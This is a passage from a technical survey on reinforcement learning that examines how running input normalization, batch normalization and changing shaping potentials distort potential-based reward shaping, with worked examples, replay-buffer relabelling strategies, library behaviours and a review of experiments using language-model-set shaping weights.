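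Programs normalize observations because measurements come in different units. A robot's joint angle may vary by 3 radians while a contact force varies by 1,000 newtons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that mixed units make gradients unstable and let some features dominate others. It lists running normalization among the most influential implementation details, since PPO can learn qualitatively different policies with and without it. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *NASDAQ* that when networks were trained to predict the next observation in difficult tasks, a few measurements with large ranges produced most of the error. This pushed the networks to neglect the other measurements.

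### How far the potential moves

For one measurement and a linear potential Φ(x) = wx̂ + b, a change from μ and σ to μ' and σ' causes a drift of

w[(σ/σ' − 1)x̂ − (μ' − μ)/σ'],

where x̂ is the old normalized value. The part with x̂ grows with the state's distance from the old mean, while the rest is the same for every state.

With w = 2, b = 0 and a mean of 0, raising σ from 1 to 2 lowers the potential from 8 to 4 at x = 4 and from 2 to 1 at x = 1. If the mean instead rises from 0 to 1 while σ stays at 1, both potentials fall by 2. In a deeper network, changing only the mean can also change the potential by different amounts at different states, because the later layers are nonlinear.

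### Averages that settle and averages that don't

A cumulative average gives every observation the same weight. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the update of the mean as

μ_t = μ_{t−1} + (x_t − μ_{t−1})/t,

so the millionth observation moves the mean by only a millionth of its distance from it. An exponential average uses a fixed fraction instead:

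μ ← βμ + (1 − β)x.

With β = 0.9999, each observation moves the mean a ten-thousandth of the way toward it, however long training has run. The mean therefore keeps fluctuating even if the agent's behavior no longer changes. For independent observations, its standard deviation is about 0.7% of σ. Successive observations in an episode are usually correlated, which makes the fluctuations larger.

*Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (2026) proves that cumulative statistics converge for normalized rewards under suitable conditions, and the same argument covers observations. The proof assumes that the data distribution does not change over time, but a learning agent's data does change, because each policy change takes the agent to different states. The documentation of Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, warns that its normalizer will be inaccurate if the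 policy changed recently.

Small steps can also add up to a large drift. Suppose an agent's position averages 0 for the first 100,000 observations, with a standard deviation of 1. It then learns to reach a new area, where its position averages 10 with the same spread. With a cumulative average and a linear potential of weight 2, the potentials become:

| Observations so far | Mean | Standard deviation | Φ at position 0 | Φ at position 10 |
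|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 200,000 | 5 | 5.1 | −1.96 | 1.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | 3.16 | −5.69 | 0.63 |

The difference between the two potentials falls from 20 to 3.9 and then rises to 6.3, because the spread of the combined old and new positions first grows and then shrinks. By the 200,000th observation, an exponential average with β = 0.9999 gives almost no weight to the old area. The standard deviation is then back to about 1, and both potentials are 20 lower than at the start.

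Normalization statistics that track the data more closely help the agent's policy network but move the potential more. Liu and colleagues criticize cumulative averages for neglecting changes in the data, and propose an exponential average of each episode's statistics. Their method leaves out episodes with unusually low returns, so it can only update after an episode has finished. If the agent runs one episode at a time, a potential with frozen weights therefore stays the same throughout each episode, which is useful for shaping.

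### Three ways to compute the shaping reward

The effect on the shaping reward depends on which statistics the program uses for each state. Suppose a robot starts at x = 4, moves to 6, then to 5, and then the episode ends. The potential is again 2x/σ, set to zero at the end of the episode, and there is no discounting. The standard deviation σ is 1 when the robot starts, 1.5 when it reaches 6, and 2 from when it reaches 5 onward.

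| Step | Both potentials cached on arrival | Both recomputed at the end with σ = 2 | Arrival recomputed, departure cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 8 − 8 = 0 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| 6 to 5 | 5 − 8 = −3 | 5 − 6 = −1 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| 5 to the end | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Sum | −8 | −4 | −10 |

If each potential is cached when the agent reaches the state, it has the same value in every shaping reward that uses it. The shaping rewards then add up to −8, the negative of the starting state's potential when it was cached. If all the potentials are recomputed with the latest normalization statistics, this is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential, and the rewards add up to −4, the negative of the starting state's potential under those statistics. Neither sum depends on the route the agent takes.

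Mixing the two methods stops the potentials from cancelling. The potential at x = 6 was 8 when the robot arrived but is 6 when the program recomputes it, which leaves an extra −2. A route that avoids x = 6 would not receive that penalty.

Recomputing both states works only if the program uses the same normalization statistics for every transition it compares. If it recomputes them after each step with the current statistics, there is still a drift term, the one derived earlier for the case where both ends of a step use the same version of the potential.

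The size of this error depends on how quickly the statistics change. With a weight of 2, a cumulative average and observations about one standard deviation from the mean, the potential moves by roughly 2/n per step after n observations. At γ = 0.99, this drift could add up to about 2 over a long trajectory when n is 100, and about 0.0002 when n is a million. With an exponential average and β = 0.9999, the total could be about 0.02 at any point in training.

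### What common libraries do

The open-source library Stable-Baselines3 normalizes observations with a wrapper called VecNormalize, a layer of code between the environment and the agent. At each step it takes these actions:

1. It keeps a copy of the raw observation and reward.
2. It updates the cumulative statistics with the new observation.
3. It normalizes the observation, limits the result to between −10 and 10, and passes it to the agent.

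How an observation is handled after normalization depends on the learning algorithm. PPO in Stable-Baselines3 uses the code in *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*, which stores each observation in the training batch as normalized on arrival and does not rescale it later. Neighboring states in a batch are therefore normalized with slightly different statistics. This suits shaping, because if a wrapper outside VecNormalize applies a frozen network to each observation once and saves the result for the next step, both steps use the same normalized version of that observation. Normalizing the raw previous observation again would break this match.

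For off-policy algorithms such as SAC, Stable-Baselines3 stores raw observations and raw rewards in the replay buffer and normalizes them only when it samples a batch (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.off_policy_algorithm*). *Source code for stable_baselines3.her.her_replay_buffer* shows that it applies the current statistics to both the state and the next state. The potential is therefore the same function for every transition in a batch, provided that its weights do not change while the program computes the batch's potentials.

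The same design can silently remove the shaping. The buffer stores the raw reward that VecNormalize received from the environment. If a wrapper outside VecNormalize adds the shaping reward, the buffer omits it and an off-policy agent trains without it. A wrapper inside VecNormalize avoids this problem. It also receives raw observations, so a frozen potential does not drift there unless it has its own running normalizer. By default, VecNormalize also divides rewards by a changing scale, which could separately break the guarantee.

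Other libraries make different choices about the average and how to stop it:

| Library | Average | How to stop the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Stable-Baselines3 | Cumulative | Set `training` to false, which also stops updates to the reward scale |
| Gymnasium | Cumulative | Set `update_running_mean` to false |
| TorchRL | Exponential, β = 0.9999 by default | Call `freeze()` |

*VecNormV2* is the normalizer in TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library. Setting its decay to 1 gives all observations equal weight. Its `frozen_copy()` method returns a copy that, according to the documentation, "keeps track of the stats but does not update them". It is unclear from this wording whether the copy follows later updates to the original, so a programmer who wants a fixed potential should check that the copy's mean and standard deviation stay the same after more training steps.

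### Batch normalization inside the potential

Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) explains that, in training mode, batch normalization uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. A sample's output therefore depends on the other samples in that batch.

Suppose a potential multiplies its batch-normalized input by 2. In a batch containing x = 4 and x = 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 2, so the potential at x = 4 is 2 × (4 − 2)/2 = 2. In a batch containing 4 and 8, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is still 2, so the potential at x = 4 is −2, even though the state and the weights are the same.

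If the program evaluates the current states in one batch and the next states in another, the two terms of each shaping reward use different potentials. Putting both into one batch gives them the same normalization statistics. The CrossQ algorithm does this for its Q-values, according to *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025).

But a shared batch does not fully restore the guarantee. Suppose the two numbers in the example are the current and next states of a single transition. An agent at x = 4 then loses 2 for leaving when it moves to 0 and gains 2 for leaving when it moves to 8. The potential of the state it leaves now depends on the action, which the theorem does not allow. This error is much smaller in a batch of hundreds of transitions, because each state has little influence on the statistics.

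In evaluation mode, batch normalization uses running estimates instead of the current batch, so the potential does not depend on the other samples, but it drifts as the estimates change. Freezing the weights of a potential network does not prevent this drift, because the running estimates continue to update unless the network is also switched to evaluation mode. *CaRe-BN* (2025) notes that these estimates matter more in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, because an agent with inaccurate statistics chooses worse actions and then trains on the resulting data.

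A potential taken from a target network can also combine old weights with new normalization statistics. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.sac.sac* moves the target network's weights only part of the way towards the critic's at each update but copies the batch-normalization estimates in full. Layer normalization avoids both problems because it computes its mean and standard deviation from the features of one sample.

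### Why a uniform shift still affects learning

When only the mean moves, a linear potential rises or falls by the same amount in every nonterminal state. The differences in potential between these states don't change, but the shift can still matter. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show how much in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, though they studied fixed potentials and chose the shift before training.

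To add a constant c to the reward of every ordinary step, they add c/(γ − 1) to the potential of every nonterminal state. The shaping reward then changes by

γc/(γ − 1) − c/(γ − 1) = c.

Terminal potentials must stay at zero, so a step that ends the episode gains c/(1 − γ), while an ordinary step gains c. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, an ordinary step gains 1 and the last step gains 100. The discounted total of these gains is 100 for every policy, so the optimal policy doesn't change, but an agent that is still learning receives a large bonus for ending the episode.

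The best shift depends on the task's ordinary reward r and the initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko want a step towards higher potential to raise the agent's estimate on the first update, and a step towards lower potential to reduce it. They choose

c = (1 − γ)Q_init − r.

They tested this with tabular Q-learning in a grid where only the goal gave a reward. For each of three initial Q-values (−1, 0 and 1), only the agents with the matching shift learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

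The shift helped less in a version of the grid with a reward of −1 per step. Some runs with the matching shift learned quickly, but others never learned within the training budget. The large bonus for ending an episode also applied when the episode hit the time limit, and the agents that never learned kept returning to the places where that had happened.

In deep Q-learning experiments on Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for every step that it keeps a pole balanced, potentials with a shift c at or below zero sped up learning, but positive values left performance close to zero. In Mountain Car, where every step gives a reward of -1, the agent solved the task reliably only with c = 0 and c = 1, and c = 1 worked best. Based on the formula, the likely reason is that a positive c rewards ending the episode, which means dropping the pole in Cart Pole but usually reaching the flag in Mountain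 Car.

Running normalization can cause such a shift during training. If the mean rises by 1 while w = 2 and σ = 1, every nonterminal potential falls by 2. At γ = 0.99, this adds 0.02 to the reward for each ordinary step and 2 to the reward for any step that ends the episode. Until the critic adjusts, its stored values for nonterminal states are 2 too low, so ending the episode looks almost 2 better than it should.

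A change in σ also changes the strength of the shaping. For tasks with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, Müller and Kudenko derive a range of less than 1 for potentials that give the right incentives at first, including at the end of an episode. A normalized potential can easily leave this range, especially early in training, when the agent has seen few states and σ may be small. Müller and Kudenko leave changing potentials to future work, but they warn that Q-values learned under the old potential may be too large or too small for the new one to guide the agent well.

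### Keeping the potential still

The simplest remedy is to scale the potential's inputs by fixed physical limits. If a joint can turn only between −3 and 3 radians, the program can divide its angle by 3 throughout training. The potential then depends only on the physical state and the network's weights.

When the limits are unknown, the program can collect statistics during a warm-up period and then freeze them. The normalizer in ChainerRL, an older library, can stop updating its statistics after a set number of samples. Choosing when to stop is hard. In the earlier example, statistics frozen after 100,000 observations would put position 10 ten standard deviations above the mean. If normalized values were capped at 10, every position beyond position 10 would have the same potential, and the shaping could no longer guide the agent there.

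The agent's policy and critic can keep updating their normalization statistics while the potential uses a separate, frozen copy. This is particularly important for a potential network trained in advance, for instance on demonstrations, because the mean and standard deviation from that training are part of the function it learned. The program should save them with the weights.

If the potential must share the agent's changing normalizer, the program can adjust the network's first layer at every update of the statistics. For one input with weight w and bias b, the new values are

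w' = wσ'/σ and b' = b + w(μ' − μ)/σ.

Substituting them gives

w'(x − μ')/σ' + b' = w(x − μ)/σ + b,

so the output for every raw x stays the same. In the example where σ rises from 1 to 2, the weight rises from 2 to 4, and the potential at x = 4 remains 4 × 4/2 = 8. If the mean also rises from 0 to 1, the bias becomes 2 and the potential is 4 × 3/2 + 2 = 8. With several inputs, each weight has its own correction, and the bias corrections add up. The later layers need no adjustment because they receive the same signals as before.

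This correction to the inputs resembles Pop-Art, which rescales a network's outputs when the statistics of its targets change, so that its unnormalized predictions stay the same. The correction fails when the normalizer clips extreme values. Suppose the weight w is 2, the mean is 0 and normalized values are clipped at 10. When σ = 1, a measurement of 25 is clipped to 10 and has a potential of 20. If σ rises to 5, the normalized value is 5 and the corrected weight is 10, so the potential jumps to 50. The correction also doesn't remove the drift that comes from a critic's learning.

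No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test a shaping potential while its input normalization drifts. In a related design, *NFQ2.0* (Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller, 2025) trained a Q-network to swing up and balance a pole on a physical cart, updating the input scaling every 10 episodes for the first half of training and then freezing it. Because the Q-network trained on all the stored data after each episode, its weights could adapt to each new scale, which a potential with frozen weights cannot do.

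## What should a replay buffer store when the potential changes?

Many off-policy programs compute the shaped reward once, when the agent acts, and store the sum r + F. If the potential later changes, the replay buffer contains stale shaping rewards, computed from old versions of the potential. In Keddouri and colleagues' system, the buffer holds 5,000 episodes and the language model can output new weights after every episode, so a training batch of 32 episodes can contain 32 versions of the potential.

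The shaping rewards in each of those episodes telescope correctly because the potential's version stays the same from start to end. But the learner fits Q(s,a) to the average target over all stored samples of action a in state s, which may come from many episodes, rather than adding up the rewards of one episode. The effect of stale rewards therefore depends on which versions of the potential go into each average.

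### When stale rewards do no harm

The condition in this section and the later bound are derived here from the definitions. Both assume a table of values trained until it fits the buffer exactly.

Suppose the potential changes only between episodes, and a share p_k of the samples of every state-action pair comes from version Φ_k. The average stored shaping reward for a transition from s to s' is then

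Σ p_k [γΦ_k(s') − Φ_k(s)] = γΦ̄(s') − Φ̄(s), where Φ̄ = Σ p_k Φ_k.

Φ̄ is a weighted average of the versions of the potential, and for a given buffer it is a fixed function of the state. The learner therefore receives ordinary shaping with a fixed potential, which leaves the best policy unchanged even though the agent never acted under Φ̄. If every version is zero at terminal states, so is Φ̄.

The next state needs no separate condition, because the version of the potential in use does not affect where an action leads. In a small buffer, the mix of versions may differ between next states by chance, which adds noise. If the potential changes at every step and the program uses matched versions, each arrival potential is one version newer than the departure potential. This adds an error of at most γδ to the average reward, where δ is the largest change in any state's potential from one version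 to the next.

The mix of old and new potentials also has to be the same in different states. In the chain A, B and G, suppose Φ(B) rises from 0 to 6 while the other potentials stay at 0. If all samples from A predate the rise and all samples from B follow it, entering B gives a shaping reward of 0 and leaving B gives −6. If both steps used the new potential, entering B would give 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The estimated value of moving from A to B is therefore 5.4 too low.

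### When the mix differs between actions

A learning agent usually takes the action it currently prefers much more often than the others, and its preference changes as it learns.

In state s from the earlier example, action a ends the episode with a reward of 1.0 and action b ends it with 0.9. Φ(s) rises from 0 to 0.5 when the buffer is half full. The agent prefers b during the first half and a during the second, and acts at random 20% of the time. It therefore takes its preferred action on 90% of visits, so 90% of b's samples are early and 90% of a's are late.

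| Action | Early stored reward | Late stored reward | Share of late samples | Learned value | Value after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 0.5 | 90% | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.4 | 10% | 0.85 | 0.4 |

The learned values favor b by 0.3, although a is better by 0.1 under both versions of the potential. Relabelling restores the correct order by recomputing the stored shaping rewards with the current potential. Without it, the learned values in this example favor b whenever a's share of late samples exceeds b's by more than 20 percentage points, because 0.5 × 0.2 equals the true difference of 0.1.

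More training on the same buffer does not help, because 0.55 and 0.85 are the correct averages of the stored data. The agent has to wait for the stale samples to leave the buffer, whereas with an online table every further update uses the current potential.

Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 samples from s and discards the oldest first, and Φ(s) stays at 0.5. The agent now prefers b, so 90% of the new samples are of b and carry a reward of 0.4. After 375 new samples, both learned values are 0.5125, and from then on a has the higher learned value. A buffer ten times as large needs ten times as many new samples. If the potential instead falls from 0.5 to 0, with a sampled mostly early and b mostly late, recovery takes about 470 new samples.

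### How large the error can become

Let N be the number of versions in the buffer. With a drift of at most δ per version, any two of them differ by less than Nδ in any state. The difference between a stored shaping reward and the one that the current version Φ_m would give is

γ[Φ_i(s') − Φ_m(s')] − [Φ_j(s) − Φ_m(s)],

where i and j are the versions used for arrival and departure. Its size is at most (1 + γ)Nδ, and averaging over samples cannot increase it. If every reward in a task changes by at most some amount, the optimal Q-values change by at most that amount divided by 1 − γ. Training on the buffer therefore moves the optimal Q-values by at most

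(1 + γ)Nδ/(1 − γ).

The agent still picks the best action if the action gap is more than twice the error, which allows for the best action looking too bad and the runner-up too good. The comparison need not use the newest version, since every fixed potential gives the same action gaps. No version is more than Nδ/2 away from the middle one in the buffer, so choosing that one halves the error. The best action is then safe if

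(1 + γ)Nδ/(1 − γ) < the action gap.

With γ = 0.99, the left side is 199Nδ. For an action gap of 0.1 and 5,000 versions, the potential may drift by only about one ten-millionth per version.

Few training runs would pass that test, but most have much smaller errors than it allows for. The bound covers the case where every transition has the maximum error in the harmful direction. If the potential moves up and down, the test can be made less strict by replacing Nδ with the largest difference between any two versions in the buffer. If the comparison is with the newest version, Nδ can be replaced with δ times the average age, in versions, of the samples for the state-action pair with the oldest samples. In short episodes, the actual error can be close to the worst case. Both actions in the example end the episode, so a rise of 0.5 can distort their comparison by at most 0.5, and the actual distortion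 is 0.4.

Keddouri and colleagues describe a formal bound on the bias of learning targets, in terms of weight drift and buffer age, as an open theoretical problem. The inequality above does not solve it, because it requires samples of every action in every state and compares final values for a buffer that no longer changes. In their system, the buffer keeps changing while the networks train, the networks generalize from one state to another, and a target network supplies values learned from earlier rewards. Several agents also adapt to one another. A useful bound must show how the error grows and fades under those conditions.

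*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) may provide some of the tools for analyzing stale shaping rewards. It studies programs that learn state values and choose actions with a predictive model. Some of these programs compute the learning target when they store a transition rather than when they sample it, so the target keeps an estimate from an old target network, much as a stored shaping reward keeps an old potential. The paper bounds the loss of the learned policy by a weighted sum of six errors, including one for how the program forms its targets and one for replay. In tasks with a fixed horizon of H steps, the bound depends only on errors from the latest H − 1 target-network periods once training has run that long. The analysis assumes that the task's rewards stay fixed, so it does not show how much stale shaping rewards would add to the bound.

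### What a storage policy can secure

Bahrpeyma separates three properties that discussions of replay often run together:

- Invariance: the arrival and departure potentials are matched versions, so the theorem for changing potentials applies to the original trajectory.
- Faithful reconstruction: the stored transition carries the shaping reward that the agent actually received.
- A stationary target: the critic's learning target does not move for reasons unrelated to the critic's own error.

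None of them implies another. Bahrpeyma compares four storage policies by these properties:

| Policy | What it secures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Store both potentials with each transition | Invariance along the original trajectory, and faithful reconstruction | Two more numbers per transition; the targets still mix versions |
| Relabel both ends with the current potential | Ordinary shaping with one fixed potential until the next change | New evaluations of the potential; the original rewards are lost and the targets move at every change |
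| Change Φ only at epoch boundaries and flush the buffer | All three, approximately, within an epoch | Old experience that the agent could have reused |
| Limit the drift rate | An approximation to all three, with an error that depends on the rate | Slower use of new information |

An epoch here is a period in which the potential stays fixed. Bahrpeyma recommends none of the four options and found no controlled study that isolates the trade-offs.

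The two-action example gives a reason to prefer relabelling both ends over storing both potentials. Storing both potentials reproduces the rewards of 1.0, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 exactly, so the learned values are still 0.55 and 0.85, and the agent still prefers the wrong action. This happens despite invariance because the invariance applies to returns along whole trajectories, while the learner compares averages over samples from different times. Relabelling both ends gives up exact reconstruction and a stationary target, but it ranks action a first.

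After relabelling, the critic still has values learned from the previous version of the potential, so it has to adjust after each change. This is easier with replay than for an online learner, because the program can update a neglected action from stored samples with the new shaping reward, without waiting for the agent to try it again. Relabelling both ends is therefore the best default of the four if the program can recompute its potential.

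### Why relabelling one end is an error

Suppose every nonterminal potential has risen by 0.5 since the agent collected the data. If the program recomputes Φ(s') but subtracts the stored Φ(s), every reward from a nonterminal state is 0.5 too high. With γ = 0.99, an agent that never finishes gains 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 in excess discounted reward, which outweighs a goal worth 10. If the program recomputes only Φ(s), every step that continues the episode is 0.495 too low, and ending early looks too attractive.

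This mistake is easy to make. To match versions, the program must save the potential it read on arriving at a state, and that value may end up in the buffer. The program later evaluates the next states to compute learning targets, and a programmer may recompute Φ(s') at the same time.

Bahrpeyma raises this possibility about Müller and Kudenko's system, which trains the potential on a vision-language model's comparisons. They write that the program recomputes the shaping rewards in the buffer, but Bahrpeyma considers it unsettled whether this updates the potentials of both states in a transition. Müller and Kudenko define the shaping reward with a single Φ for both states, so the natural reading is that both are updated.

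### What relabelling requires

To relabel a transition, the program needs the task reward without the shaping term, the inputs to the potential for both states, and a flag that marks true terminal states. If the buffer stores only the sum r + F, the program cannot recover the task reward without the old potentials.

Keddouri and colleagues point out that off-policy learners normally store shaped rewards and lack the data needed to recompute them. Their own system would need to store little extra data. The five features used to compute the potential never change, so if the buffer stored their values for each state, the program could recompute any shaping reward exactly with the latest weights. None of the four training conditions they compared does this.

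Relabelling takes more computation when the potential reads images. Müller and Kudenko update such a potential every 4,000 steps and then recompute the shaping rewards for a buffer of up to 200,000 transitions. Their baselines with fixed rewards used buffers of 1,000,000. Relabelling the whole buffer takes about 200,000 evaluations of the potential, one for each stored state. Relabelling each batch on sampling would take 1,024 evaluations per batch, because their batches hold 512 transitions and each transition has two states. Relabelling the whole buffer therefore takes fewer evaluations if the program trains on more than about 195 batches between changes of the potential. A critic changes with almost every batch, so relabelling on sampling takes fewer evaluations when the potential comes from the critic.

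### Flushing and reweighting

Flushing the buffer removes every stale shaping reward, but it also throws away transitions whose states, actions and task rewards are still correct. Flushing makes most sense when the program cannot recompute the potential, for example because a person supplied its values. Bahrpeyma adds that the potential must stay frozen during every critic update in the epoch. The target network must follow the same schedule, or it will keep supplying values from the previous epoch.

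Freezing the potential achieves less without also emptying the replay buffer. One of Keddouri and colleagues' two remedies divides training into phases and keeps the weights fixed within each, which they describe as exact invariance within a phase. This is true only of data collected during that phase. The schedule as they define it does not empty the buffer, so batches mix versions of the potential until 5,000 new episodes have replaced the old ones. If a run of 100,000 episodes had ten equal phases, this would take half of every phase after the first.

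Sampling recent transitions more often is a compromise between keeping old data and discarding it. *GB-DQN* (2025), a method for environments that change during training, combines two sampling priorities, one that decays exponentially with a transition's age and one that favors large prediction errors. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) adjusts sampling priorities according to how much a change in the environment affects transitions. When shaping rewards are stale, sampling recent transitions more often also lowers the error bound because it lowers the average age of the sampled data.

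Importance weights can undo this benefit. Prioritized replay often multiplies each update by such a weight to correct for uneven sampling, and *GB-DQN* does so too. If the weights fully corrected for it, stale samples would count as much on average as under uniform sampling. These methods also address a harder problem than a changing potential, because an old transition may show an outcome that can no longer happen once the environment changes. If only the potential changes, the program can correct the reward and keep the rest of the transition.

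### Limiting the drift rate

Keddouri and colleagues' other remedy is to smooth the weights. After each episode, the new weights are

w_t = αw_LLM + (1 − α)w_{t−1},

where w_LLM is the language model's latest answer and α = 0.2. The potential then drifts by at most α‖w_LLM − w_{t−1}‖ times the length of the longest feature vector. Keddouri and colleagues present this as a bound on the potential's drift and make no claim that it bounds the error in learned values.

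Whether smoothing is slow enough for a replay buffer depends on the buffer's length. Suppose an operator changes the instruction once, and the language model gives a new answer that then stays fixed. With α = 0.2, the weights move 99% of the way to the new answer within 21 episodes. The buffer spans 5,000 episodes, so it soon contains almost entirely old weights and new ones, much as it would after a sudden change. To keep the whole buffer close to one version of the weights, α would have to be well below 1/5,000.

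The language model may give slightly different weights each time it receives the same instruction, and smoothing at this speed reduces that random variation. If the variations are independent, α = 0.2 cuts their standard deviation to a third, which may be a large part of why smoothing helped in the experiments. The storage policy does not guarantee matched versions, because slow drift makes a mismatch smaller without removing it.

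### Returns over several steps

In a target built from n real rewards and a stored value, the shaping terms between the first and last state cancel if the program uses matched versions of the potential or relabels the whole window of n transitions with one version.

The shaping terms at intermediate states may not cancel when only part of a multi-step window has been relabelled. Suppose the program relabels single transitions as it samples them and writes the new rewards back to the buffer. A three-step window might then contain two rewards from version 8 of the potential followed by one from version 3, which leaves γ²[Φ_8(s₂) − Φ_3(s₂)] in the return. The program should relabel all the transitions in a window with the same version of the potential.

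If each window is consistent, longer ones reduce the harm from stale rewards, because only the two end states can carry an old potential. By the same argument as for single steps, worked out here, stale rewards move the learned values by at most

(1 + γ^n)Nδ/(1 − γ^n).

With γ = 0.99, this is 199Nδ for single steps and about 20Nδ for n = 10. The calculation leaves out the separate bias that arises when multi-step targets use actions from an old policy. That bias grows with n, so lengthening the window reduces one error but increases another.

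Even a fixed potential can fail to cancel over several steps. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen pretrained model to estimate how far a language agent has progressed through a task. The model compares the agent's situation with a list of milestones and returns a potential between 0 and 1. The shaping reward uses the discount factor γ, but the return uses a smaller one, γρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. As in generalized advantage estimation, the smaller factor leaves part of each intermediate potential uncancelled. Zhao and colleagues want this remainder because it gives the agent credit for early progress.

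It can also give a failed attempt more credit than a successful one. Suppose γ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, and one attempt reaches a potential of 0.8 on its first step, stays there and fails. Its shaped return is 0.8. Another attempt makes no visible progress for 19 steps, then completes the task on the 20th, earning a task reward of 1 and raising the potential by 1. Its shaped return is 0.9^19 × 2, or about 0.27. The frozen potential therefore does not make this method policy-invariant, and neither relabelling nor any other storage policy could.

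### Learning without a replay buffer

On-policy algorithms such as PPO collect a batch, train on it and discard it. If the potential changes only between batches, all the shaped rewards in a batch use the same version, so none need relabeling. When an episode continues from one batch into the next, the rewards in each part are shaped with that batch's potential, and the critic's value estimate for the last state in the batch replaces the return from the rest of the episode.

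That estimate can still be out of date. As Bahrpeyma notes, on-policy learners avoid mixing versions in a buffer, but they still face changing rewards and advantage estimates, and their critic has to follow the potential. They avoid stale rewards but need more data, since they cannot keep reusing old experience.

### Relabelling in preference-based learning

Researchers met the same problem earlier in preference-based learning, where a person compares short clips of an agent's behavior and a network learns a reward function from the comparisons. The reward changes whenever the network learns from new comparisons. Christiano and colleagues therefore used on-policy algorithms in 2017, which work better when rewards change.

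*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made off-policy learning work by relabelling the entire replay buffer after every update of the reward network. The agent could therefore reuse even its first experience, which it had gathered with a bonus for visiting varied states before anyone had compared any clips. Relabelling significantly improved performance over ten runs with a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk from 1,400 comparisons.

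The result supports relabelling in general, but relabelling may help less with shaping. In PEBBLE the learned network supplies the whole reward, so old labels reflect an outdated version of the task. Even an even mix of versions would train the agent towards an average of old and new goals. With potential-based shaping, an even mix leaves the best policy unchanged, so relabelling matters only to the extent that the mix is uneven.

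*PRIMT* (2025), which builds on PEBBLE and learns rewards from the judgments of foundation models, still relabels every reward in the buffer whenever it has a new reward model. Müller and Kudenko based their settings on an earlier system from the same line of work and turned its learned reward into a potential. But they warn that frequent changes in the shaping rewards may hinder convergence, and they suggest designing agents to handle such changes as future work.

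## What have experiments with changing potentials in deep reinforcement learning found?

Few experiments in deep reinforcement learning vary how a potential changes while keeping the rest of training the same. Keddouri and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using a language model to turn an operator's instruction into five weights for a potential. Setting new weights before every episode ruined learning in one task but did little harm in two others. They attribute the failure to the changing potential, but several of their own results are hard to reconcile with that explanation.

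### Frozen, smoothed and freely changing weights

The agents learned with QMIX, an off-policy method for teams that share one reward. Each agent estimates the value of its own actions, and a network called the mixer combines these estimates into one value for the team. Each run lasted 100,000 episodes, with the target network updated every 200 episodes.

There were three tasks:

- In Simple Spread, three agents must each cover a different landmark without colliding. They receive a reward at every step, for 25 steps.
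- In Level-Based Foraging, three agents on an 8 by 8 grid collect food, but only if enough of them load it at the same moment. They receive no reward until they manage this.
- In SMAC 3m, three marines fight three enemy marines in a simplified version of StarCraft II. They receive rewards for damage and for winning.

Keddouri and colleagues compared agents without shaping to agents whose shaping weights followed one of three schedules. In the least restricted schedule, the language model set new weights before every episode, and these could change because the operator's instruction changed or because the model produced different weights for the same instruction. The other two schedules applied the remedies from the previous section. One froze the weights within long phases, and the other smoothed them with α = 0.2. The table gives the mean success rate and standard deviation over five runs,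 in percent.

| Weights | Simple Spread | Level-Based Foraging | SMAC 3m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 74.4 ± 5.4 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 98.8 ± 0.5 |
| New every episode | 15.2 ± 3.0 | 95.0 ± 2.4 | 96.4 ± 4.3 |
| Frozen in phases | 84.1 ± 4.6 | 94.4 ± 1.5 | 99.8 ± 0.4 |
| Smoothed | 86.7 ± 2.7 | 95.9 ± 1.7 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |

All five Simple Spread runs with new weights every episode failed, scoring between 11.7% and 18.0%. The worst run with smoothed weights beat the best run without shaping. Keddouri and colleagues describe these as best-checkpoint figures. If so, the agents with constantly changing weights never learned the task well, rather than learning it and then losing it.

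Both stabilized schedules did significantly better than no shaping in Simple Spread (p = 0.006 for smoothing and 0.018 for freezing), but they did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.32). Keddouri and colleagues suggest that smoothing scored higher because gentle drift acts as a curriculum, but a gap of 2.6 points over five runs could easily be chance.

In Level-Based Foraging, every kind of shaping worked, including the one that failed in Simple Spread. Keddouri and colleagues acknowledge that fixed, hand-set weights on the same features would probably have solved the task too. They did not run that control in any task, so their results don't show that changing the weights is better than keeping them fixed.

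They propose that the effect of changing weights depends on how well the agents do without shaping. If unshaped agents fail, any shaping helps. If unshaped agents partly succeed, unstable shaping can ruin their performance, and if they are nearly perfect, shaping is redundant. They offer this as a hypothesis because they had only one task in each class, and the tasks also differ in how often rewards come and how long episodes last.

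### Does a moving potential explain the failure?

Keddouri and colleagues attribute the failure to four effects of changing weights: shaping rewards that no longer telescope, stale rewards in the replay buffer, an objective that moves faster than the agents can adapt, and noisy learning targets. The weights stayed fixed within each episode, so telescoping cannot have failed in the way they derive, but the other three effects remain possible explanations.

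The replay buffers of failed and successful runs both contained stale rewards, since neither freezing nor smoothing removes old rewards. Unless instructions changed much more often than phases did, the failed runs differed from the successful ones mainly in how much the weights jittered between episodes.

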